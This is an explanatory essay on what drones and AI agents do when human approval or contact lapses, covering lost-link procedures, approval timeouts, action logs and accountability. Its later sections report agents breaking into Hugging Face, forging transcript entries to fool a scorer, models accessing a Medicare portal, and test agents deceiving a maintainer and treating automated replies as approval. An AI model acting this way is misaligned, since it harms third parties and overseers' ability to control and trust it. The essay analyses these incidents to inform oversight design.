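Drones lose communications far more often than nuclear forces do. Their designers program them with a lost-link procedure, which the aircraft follows when its control signal fails.

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The signal will probably return soon | The battery or fuel runs out |
| Climb | A hill or building is blocking the signal | The drone enters airspace that others are using |
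| Return | The way home is clear and navigation works | Jammed navigation leads the drone astray |
| Land | The ground below is empty | The drone comes down on a road or in enemy hands |
| Continue the mission | The orders still fit the situation | The situation has changed and nobody can say so |

Many procedures combine these. Schubarth (2016) describes the default of ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for small drones. The aircraft climbs or descends to a set altitude and flies back to where it started. A helicopter-type drone then lands, while a fixed-wing drone circles. The owner can also program the drone to finish its task before returning.

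Under the FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a 2016 notice from the US aviation regulator, the procedure for larger drones in shared airspace should include at least the route, the altitudes, the points where the drone will circle, and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible. Air traffic controllers must have these details. Automatic recovery is meant to keep the flight predictable, according to *System Considerations*, a US Navy training text. If controllers know where a drone will go, they can move other aircraft out of its way even though they cannot command it. Flights become less predictable when every manufacturer and operator uses a different procedure, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*.

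The procedure can also fail. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 3,150 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The Fire Scout should have returned to base, but it flew about 20 nautical miles north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* places the helicopter about 40 miles from the capital.

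The operators regained control after switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted the helicopter's flights and developed a fix. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's unfortunate action also contributed. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but ordinary flying hours reveal little about a fallback that runs only when the link fails.

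Emergency missions on the Predator, a US Air Force drone, have failed in different ways. One aircraft crashed after losing its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017, and it never attempted its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). In an earlier crash, a US Air Force investigation found that a computer fault had probably corrupted the emergency mission. The drone followed it towards a wrong location and altitude until it hit the ground.

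The third crash happened when only half of the link was working. A drone needs one channel to receive commands and another to send information back. The crew briefly lost both and assumed that the aircraft had begun its emergency mission. But the command channel had recovered while the information channel had not, so the drone was still obeying the crew's controls, which had the throttle at idle. U.S. Air Force investigators described it as "commanded in the blind". It descended until it crashed. Both the crew and the drone had reasonable procedures for losing contact, but the drone did not follow its own because it was still receiving commands.

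### When an approval request times out

An approval timeout is the point at which an agent stops waiting for an answer and follows its default. The approval request may come from the agent itself or from an outside check that has returned the "escalate" verdict. The agent's options resemble a drone's: it can wait, try another person or channel, undo its recent changes, bring the work to a tidy stopping point, or carry on.

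The Predator's problem can also arise with AI agents. At one in the morning, an agent may give up waiting for a manager to approve a payment and pay a different supplier. If the manager approves the original payment at two and the approval still counts, the company pays twice. Each request should therefore have an expiry time, and the manager should be able to see whether the agent is still waiting.

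The principal can choose between waiting and carrying on with a simple rule. The agent should proceed only if

*p* × *C* < *W*,

where *p* is the chance that proceeding is a mistake, *C* is the cost of that mistake and *W* is the cost of waiting for an answer.

Suppose it is midnight, the manager will be back at eight, and waiting costs $250 an hour, so *W* is $2,000. The chance of a mistake is 0.5%. If the agent is about to delete what may be the only copy of a customer database, a mistake would mean an irreversible loss of $1 million. The expected cost is 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000, which is more than *W*, so the agent should stop. If it is instead about to change a setting that engineers can restore, a mistake would cost $50,000 in repairs and lost business. The expected cost is 0.005 × $50,000 = $250, which is less than *W*, so the agent should proceed.

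*W* covers only the cost of future waiting. At four in the morning, the agent has already lost $1,000 that it cannot recover. Waiting another four hours will cost $1,000, so the case for going ahead without the manager is weaker than it was at midnight. An agent that also counted past delays would reach $5,000 after 20 hours and delete the database merely because nobody had answered for a long time. If the cost of waiting jumps at some hour, such as a payment deadline, the principal needs to include that in *W*.

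The law of negligence contains a similar comparison. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is at fault for omitting a precaution if the burden of taking it would have been less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Blycha and colleagues apply this kind of weighing to agents and conclude that a responsible director could not deploy an unpredictable agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

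As with negligence, *C* has to include harm to others. If the database belongs to a hospital, most of the harm from deleting it falls on patients, so a company that counts only its own losses will proceed too often. An average can also mislead, because a firm that a $1 million loss would bankrupt has reason to stop even when the expected cost of proceeding is somewhat below the cost of waiting.

### Who estimates the chance of a mistake?

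The obvious way to apply the rule is to let the agent estimate *p* when the timeout arrives. For the database, the break-even chance is $2,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.2%, so an agent that estimates the chance at 0.1% instead of 0.5% will delete it. For the change of setting, the break-even chance is 4%, so the agent would still be right to proceed even if the true chance were seven times its estimate.

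Estimates as small as 0.2% are hard to check. If an agent has made no mistakes in *n* comparable cases, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. An estimate below 0.2% for deleting databases would therefore need about 1,500 deletions without a mistake to support it, while an estimate below 4% for changing settings would need only 75 changes. Few companies delete 1,500 databases, and the deletions would have to be comparable. As a result, there is the least evidence about rare and drastic actions, where the estimate matters most.

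The estimate also depends on the agent's understanding of the situation, which may be wrong. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy will rate deleting it as safe. Asking it to think again may not help if it repeats the same assumption.

Selection makes this worse, because the agent proceeds in the cases it rates as safe, including those it misjudges. Suppose an agent's requests time out 1,000 times. The true chance of a mistake is 0.1% in 900 of these cases and 5% in the other 100. The agent rates 20 of the risky cases as safe and judges the rest correctly. It then proceeds in 920 cases and expects 0.92 mistakes. The true expected number is 1.9, more than half of it from the 20 misjudged cases. The average chance of a mistake is about 0.21%, just over the break-even for the database, even though the agent judged 98% of the cases correctly.

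Finally, an attacker who can hide instructions in a document may convince the agent that a deletion is routine, and may also flood the manager's inbox so that the agent's request goes unanswered. If a low estimate and no reply are enough for the agent to proceed, the attacker needs to control only those two things.

It is safer for the principal to sort actions into classes by their worst plausible cost before the task begins, and to decide then what the agent should do after a timeout in each class. The estimated chance of a mistake can then come from records of similar actions, subject to a fixed minimum. If the minimum is 1% and waiting costs $2,000, the agent could proceed only when a mistake would cost less than $200,000. It could still use its own estimate to stop below that limit, but not to proceed above it.

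### Stopping can do damage too

A rule for when to stop assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't always true. A drone that switches off its engine falls. An agent that halts while moving customer records may leave them split between two systems, so that neither works, and one that stops after updating five of ten servers may leave machines that can no longer communicate with each other.

The US bombers turned back at a point chosen beforehand, from which they could still get home. An agent likewise needs to ask for approval before the step that would make stopping disruptive, and early enough to get an answer. An agent moving customer records, for example, would need to ask before it takes the old system offline. It could also check first that someone is on duty, and postpone the move if nobody is.

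Database software has long helped with this by grouping changes into transactions. If a program fails partway through a transaction, none of the changes take effect. Emails, payments and orders to other companies cannot be rolled back this way, so the agent needs a planned stopping point for them, much like the places the FAA wants drone operators to choose for ending a flight. People and programs that depend on the agent also need to be notified that it has stopped, just as air traffic controllers need to know a drone's lost-link route.

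Sometimes waiting is more dangerous than acting. If an agent detects a thief copying patient records, the thief can take more of them every minute that nobody answers. The expected harm from wrongly disconnecting one computer may be small in comparison, so the principal can authorize that step in advance. If the agent always stopped when nobody answered, a thief could continue copying records by keeping the security team busy.

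### Too many requests

Principals can avoid many hard choices about silence by having someone available to answer, but each answer may become less reliable as the agent asks more often, because of approval fatigue. If 0.5% of requests are mistakes, a reviewer who gets 100 requests a day will see a bad one every two days on average. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.5% of the time.

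This changes the proceed-or-wait calculation, which assumed that the manager would catch the mistake. If the manager catches only a share *r* of mistakes, waiting prevents an expected loss of *r* × *p* × *C*. For the database, that is $5,000 × *r*, so an eight-hour wait is worth its $2,000 cost only if the manager would catch at least 40% of such mistakes. A manager who approves by reflex will catch fewer, so the company pays for the delay and, if the deletion is a mistake, probably loses the database anyway. The remedy is to improve the review, for example by showing the manager how many live customer accounts the deletion would remove. Letting the agent skip the review would avoid the delay but leave the expected loss at $5,000.

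The same calculation helps decide which requests to send at all. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a two-minute check costs $2. If the chance of a mistake is 0.5% and the reviewer catches every one, the check pays for itself only when a mistake would cost more than $400. Requests below that level lose money and take attention the reviewer needs for the database. A principal could drop them, group them into one daily summary, or let the agent proceed and report.

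In a 1958 exercise that kept B-52s in the air, bomber headquarters similarly sent crews frequent routine messages that needed no answer, and used a distinct type of message to commit them to combat. The routine messages would have let a crew notice a dead radio without having to decide anything. An agent can likewise send regular progress notes and keep its requests for approval few and easy to tell apart from those notes.

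### What agent products do by default

In 2025, common agent products mostly treated silence as a reason to wait or as a refusal. Claude Code asked before editing files or running most commands, and waited until the user replied. When a program ran it with no user present, it refused actions that nobody had permitted in advance. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saved the agent's state at an approval request and waited indefinitely. Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, paused on some sensitive websites if the user became inactive or left the page.

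Older software for releasing new code also waits for approval, but only for a limited time. On GitHub, a release that needed a reviewer's approval failed if nobody approved it within 30 days. Amazon's equivalent service gave reviewers seven days by default. A time limit prevents anyone from approving a forgotten request months later, when the reasons for it no longer apply.

These defaults apply only while permission requests are turned on, and Claude Code let users turn them off with a setting whose name contained the word "dangerously". In the many sessions that Anthropic found running with full automatic approval, the agent never asks for permission, so a user's silence has no meaning. Some users may have turned requests off after an agent spent the night waiting for permission to run a harmless test. Developers could make this less tempting by letting users set different timeouts for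 different kinds of action. A harmless test could then go ahead after a few minutes without an answer, while a deletion would always wait for approval.

Vendors change such settings with software updates, and a company may also have changed them for its own use. The most reliable way to find out what an agent does is to trigger an approval request in a test environment, leave it unanswered and watch what happens. The test should also cover an approval that arrives late and a notification that never gets through, since the Fire Scout and the Predators failed in conditions that rarely arose in ordinary flying.

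## What can reviewing the record afterwards achieve?

By the time the sleeping programmer wakes, the agent has either waited for an answer or deleted the old database. If it deleted the database, a person can only judge the deletion afterwards. How well they can judge it depends on the action log, a time-stamped record of what the agent received, did and caused.

People use such logs for four purposes:

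- to reconstruct an event;
- to decide who should answer for it;
- to correct the next grant of authority;
- to deter people from misusing the system, since somebody may check.

None of these prevents the first harm. A log that serves one purpose well can also be poor for another. In the best-documented military case, the ship's recordings let investigators reconstruct an aircraft's flight almost second by second, yet the inquiry found no one on the ship at fault.

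### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran also used for fighters. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, killing all 290 people on board, according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*.

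The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with data from the ship's computers. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where analysts considered the data as good as any they had worked with. The airliner had stayed inside its air corridor and climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. The ship's main system had received only a civilian-type IFF code from it.

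But the crew remembered the aircraft descending. The petty officer who tracked aircraft had repeatedly told his superiors that this one was losing altitude and speeding up towards the ship. Three others also thought it was descending, though perhaps not independently. The petty officer's own console would have shown its altitude rising. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on what his officers told him. He decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

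The crew had also labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter, because one operator had seen an IFF code that Iranian F-14s used. He had pointed his equipment at the airport, and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. The investigators thought he might have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground.

The tapes also corrected the public account. The Navy had initially claimed that the airliner was descending and transmitting on a frequency reserved for fighters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to weigh the Vincennes crew's memories against those of sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, who remembered the aircraft climbing.

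The tapes left some questions unanswered. Analysts could not extract data from the display system, so nobody knows what the captain and two senior officers did at their consoles. Analysts also could not tell from the tapes why a trained sailor reported the opposite of what his screen showed. A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who expects an attack rejects information that does not fit.

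Two senior reviewers disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft that close could still attack from 13,000 feet. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The tapes could show what information was available on the ship, but not what Rogers would have done if someone had read it to him correctly.

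### Corrections without blame

The investigation produced some specific corrections. Crist committed to changing guidance that told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so the chairman recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports that arrive just before firing.

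These corrections help only the crews that receive them. Fifteen years later, the Patriot inquiry (described earlier) again found criteria that made a friendly aircraft look hostile.

The chairman concluded that no culpable conduct on the Vincennes had caused the accident. He thought Rogers had reasonably relied on his team, which had made mistakes under extreme pressure. He held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that the correct data had been on the ship's screens, and that another ship had interpreted the same information correctly.

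Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The settlement came before any judgment, so no international court ruled on who was responsible, even though the flight data were excellent. It probably also mattered that the officers who reviewed the case belonged to the organization that had trained the crew and written its rules.

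### A weapon that destroys its own record

The Vincennes returned with its tapes, but when a Harpy dives into a radar, the explosion may destroy whatever data the weapon had stored about the signal it detected. With a working link, the operator's station can save a copy. If jamming has cut the link, everything the weapon recorded after that moment may be lost. The record is therefore likely to be poorest for attacks that no person was watching.

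The launching unit can still keep a record of the target criteria, the software version, and the time and area limits. Investigators can use this record to establish what the commander authorized, but they may never learn whether the software mistook an airport radar for a military one. Designers could have the weapon send a short transmission or release a recorder before impact, but either would add weight and cost, and the enemy might detect the transmission or find the recorder.

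AI agents have a large advantage here. Another computer can store an agent's log at little cost, and the log survives whatever the agent does, as long as the agent cannot access it.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store.

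In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they studied a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

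Reviewers found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. On 10 July, one agent posted Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers by uploading malicious datasets, and about 700 eventually took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

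The investigators also tested how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators also had to estimate when actions happened, because the transcripts did not give a time for each one. They checked their estimates against 20 exact times. They do not know why a large group of agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.

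They also had far more text than people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One of these reviewers missed a large amount of data, and the error went unnoticed for some time. Another described an agent's malicious code change but did not make clear that the agent had disguised it. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewers were lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

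The investigators also depended on OpenAI, which set the dates in scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, and the investigators revised their findings substantially after receiving a broader set. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

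Their agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. Those questions matter most for correcting the next grant of authority. OpenAI can close the gap in its software store without knowing why so many agents used it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which METR says could take weeks or months.

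### Actions, reasoning and forged entries

Reviewers can't assume that an agent's written reasoning reflects its actual motives. Suppose an agent writes that a database is only a test copy and then deletes it. Reviewers can confirm the deletion by checking the database server, but they have no comparable way to confirm that the agent believed the database was a test copy, or that this belief was why it deleted the database. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints to test questions and found that when its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time.

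For this reason, reasoning is weaker evidence than action. But this ranking is less clear for the Hugging Face agents, which forged some of the actions in their transcripts and wrote openly about doing so. They believed the scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task properly. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. They seemed uninterested in changing their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure why.

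Some agents replaced part of the system that ran their commands. The transcript then recorded one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the output in the transcript is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear forgeries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, and the preparations remained visible, but a more thorough forgery might leave no trace.

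A log entry is therefore strong evidence of an action only if something outside the agent's control recorded it. In the case of the cracked pumps, the bank's confirmation that £8,400 left the account is better evidence than the agent's note that it made a payment. The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping because it can show investigators where to look.

The forgeries also show why deterrence works mainly on people. A clerk who thinks of using an agent to look up a neighbour's medical file may decide against it if the log carries the clerk's name, someone reads the log, and the clerk could lose their job. The ExploitGym agents also expected their work to be checked, but many responded by trying to falsify the record. OpenAI had not turned on the check they were trying to defeat.

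Developers can use logs to train a model to behave better. But if they reward how clean the logs look, they risk teaching the model to produce clean-looking logs without behaving better.

### Eighty-four days

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they broke in. Discovery took far longer in Australia, where OpenAI models gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the models gained access. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a related allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

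Discovery took between 44 and 74 of those days, depending on when in August it happened, and notifying the government took the remaining 10 to 40. Better monitoring could shorten the time to discovery, but notice calls for a deadline because it depends on people who already know. Until the government knew, it could not search its own records for the access or decide whether to warn anyone.

A long delay also makes review less useful for correcting future grants of authority. If a company renews an agent's authority every night and takes 84 days to find a fault, it renews the faulty authority 84 times. A daily check of a few high-risk actions may therefore be more useful than a thorough quarterly review.

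### What to record, and who should keep it

The pump payment illustrates what a useful log contains.

| Entry | Example | What it lets a reviewer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay tonight's approved invoices", with the invoice and order the agent received | Whether anyone asked for this |
| Authority in force | The payment rules as they stood on Tuesday night | Whether the agent was allowed to do it |
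| Action | A payment of £8,400, with the time | What the agent did |
| Effect | The bank's confirmation and the new balance | Whether it worked, and what else changed |
| Model version | The exact model, software and settings | Whether the same agent would do it again |

The log has to preserve the agent's authority as it stood at the time. If the finance manager adds the warehouse rule on Wednesday and the log only points to the current rules, Tuesday's payment will look like a breach. The list of what the agent received would show that it never saw the warehouse manager's email, so the remedy is to give it that information rather than train it to be more careful.

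Recording a model's name helps less if nobody can run that model again. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the investigators could not question it. Engineers who keep the model can recreate the situation in a test environment, whereas nobody can return a human crew to the same state of tiredness. They need to repeat the test many times, because an agent may act differently each time. If it misbehaves in 2% of runs, there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that 100 independent runs will show no misbehavior.

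The agent should not control its own log. It may need to add entries, but its credentials should not let it change or delete them, and separate software should record the effects of its actions. One common safeguard stores a digital fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that a later change to an entry produces a mismatch. This does not reveal entries that were false from the start, or show that someone has deleted the end of the log unless a person elsewhere holds the latest fingerprint.

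The team that runs the agent is also a poor choice as the log's only keeper, because the log may show that the team made a mistake. The company's auditors or an outside firm could hold a copy. A business affected by the agent's actions will often have its own records to compare with the log. Each extra copy adds risk, though, because logs can contain passwords and customers' private data. Those who keep copies need to remove what reviewers will not use and set a date for deleting the rest.

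The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the systems in use. Suppliers and the organizations that use them must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

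None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act describes what the logs are for and mostly leaves their contents open. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for known faces. Those entries include the times of use and the people who verified a match. A supplier could probably comply without recording the authority in force. The minimum retention period of six months would have been long enough for the Medicare access, but not for a fault that takes a year to surface. An ordinary coding agent is not usually high-risk under the Act, which also exempts systems that serve only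 military purposes.

### Who answers for the harm?

If a log shows that a person approved a harmful action, that person is easy to blame, even if they barely controlled the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nominal supervisor absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

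The finance manager could end up in this position. Suppose the company allows an hour each morning to check 150 reserved invoices, which is 24 seconds each. The log will contain 150 approvals in the manager's name. Unless it also includes what the manager could see and how little time they had, a bad payment will look like the manager's carelessness, even though the company set the workload.

Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* accepts that organizations can push blame down onto operators while senior leaders plead ignorance. But Filler denies that AI makes this unavoidable, and attributes any gap in accountability to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". In Filler's view, commanders who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for how they defined, tested and limited it. Filler also separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result,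 from accountability, which requires a person to answer for that result.

Filler's example is a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. She loses her command because a captain is accountable for the ship even when absent. The Vincennes review found no fault in a captain who was awake and turned the firing key himself. The contrast supports Filler's claim that institutions choose when to hold someone accountable, though there may be good reasons for treating combat differently.

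His argument helps less in deciding who should be held responsible. Dozens of people may have chosen the model, written the bounds and set the workload, and perhaps none could have foreseen the result alone. A fair review would establish whether each person had the information, time and power to prevent the harm. A supervisor who lacked any of these should not be blamed in place of the people who designed the job that way.

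The law can avoid some of this difficulty by holding the organization responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. They also argue that an agent's unpredictability is a poor excuse. Under the negligence cases they cite, to be liable a defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions therefore make it harder for later companies to claim that they could not have foreseen similar harm.

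California is making a related argument in court. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given the models and the flawed environment in which OpenAI chose to test them.

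In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He adds that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 for 80 incidents, roughly the value of the free computing credits used in the METR investigation. A court could count violations differently, but the ordered changes and the loss of profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

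According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK reports it, OpenAI itself told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that records and reports such incidents may be supplying evidence against itself, while one that keeps poor logs has less to hand over. Courts can partly correct this by assuming that records a company destroyed when it had a duty to keep them were unfavorable to it. That does not help with records the company never made, so lawmakers who want honest logs need to require them before an incident and penalize companies that don't keep them.

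## Do AI agents stay within the bounds they are given?

An action log may show that an agent deleted a database but not what went wrong. The programmer may never have mentioned databases. She may have allowed the agent to delete one named "archive", unaware that a colleague had started keeping live orders in it. Or she may have told it to leave every database alone, and it deleted one anyway.

These failures need different remedies. If nobody set a bound, someone has to write one. If the bound was wrong, its author has to check it against the current systems. If the agent exceeded a clear and correct bound, rewording the bound may not help much. The programmer then has to get a better-behaved agent or remove the agent's access to the database.

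The Patriot crew in Kuwait followed incorrect bounds, and the agent that paid for the cracked pumps had no bound to break. In 2026, testers also recorded AI agents exceeding plainly stated bounds.

### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In late July 2026, it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

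According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs (8%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

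Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to approved organizations, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs (21%). Sol's two actions occurred in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had 44 runs in total and no recorded violations. The overall rate of 8% therefore depends heavily on how many times AISI ran each model.

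According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' prompt identified the simulated networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. The agent that targeted the software project exceeded a stated bound, since the project was not part of those networks. Sol's two actions are better described as cases where nobody had set a bound, because they involved outside accounts and services, which AISI considered off limits but no instruction covered. Mythos 5's actions include both kinds. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four of its runs used outside services much as Sol did.

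AISI also gave the agent a faulty prompt in a number of runs, which led it to treat leaving the intended scope as the only way to succeed. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards going out of bounds, but some agents did so even with correct instructions.

### Did the agent know its targets were real?

An agent that assumes everything it meets is part of an exercise could break a bound by mistake. iTnews reports that Mythos 5 mistook two real developers, unconnected with the test, for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. It wrote in its reasoning that the site it was using was probably real, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the scenario. To that extent, this resembles the Patriot's misidentification of the Tornado.

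Later experiments make an honest mistake a less convincing explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, adds that it continued even after it repeatedly received information that the targets were real people outside the evaluation. Better information, which would probably have saved the Tornado, did not reliably stop Mythos 5.

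Anthropic restarted the original run from one point in its transcript to see what different models would do next. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than the 21% of full runs partly because it covers only agents that had already reached that point. Still, the gap between models starting from the same point suggests that the model matters a great deal.

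*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognized they were being tested. If they recognized the test, they might behave worse outside it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, so replacing Mythos 5 would not remove the risk.

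### The simulation reported in September

AISI next tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers switched off but this time entirely inside a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

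AISI then gave Astra clearer instructions, which limited it to the local systems on a list. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, which clearly exceeded the bound. The 29.2% is harder to interpret because it may include both agents that read a loose bound generously and agents that ignored it. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra justified some of its attacks by saying that they were harmless or that nothing prohibited them. Under the second justification, a target missing from the list of permitted targets is still allowed unless something explicitly forbids it.

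Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Designers of approval systems therefore have to consider automatic replies as well as silence. An agent could also take an out-of-office message that ends "please go ahead with anything urgent" as approval.

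The 8% and 29.2% rates come from tests that differed from ordinary use. In both, the agents' task was to break into computers, and the filters that released products carry were off. The July runs also affected one another, because one agent left material in public that later agents found and used. In the September test, AISI used what it knew about earlier incidents to look for a failure it already suspected. A high rate in such a test shows that the failure is possible and easy to provoke, but not how often it would happen in an office.

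The rate for ordinary work could be lower, since an agent that reconciles invoices has little reason to attack anyone. But the tests counted only serious violations, so neither figure includes an agent reading a confidential file or using an administrator's account, which may happen far more often than attacks on a stranger's software.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the September test, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was artificial. This could have raised the rate if Astra thought nobody could get hurt, or lowered it if Astra suspected someone was watching. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because a model's claim that its targets are simulated may not be a valid excuse.

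### When the test itself was wrong

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A fourth incident surfaced in August.

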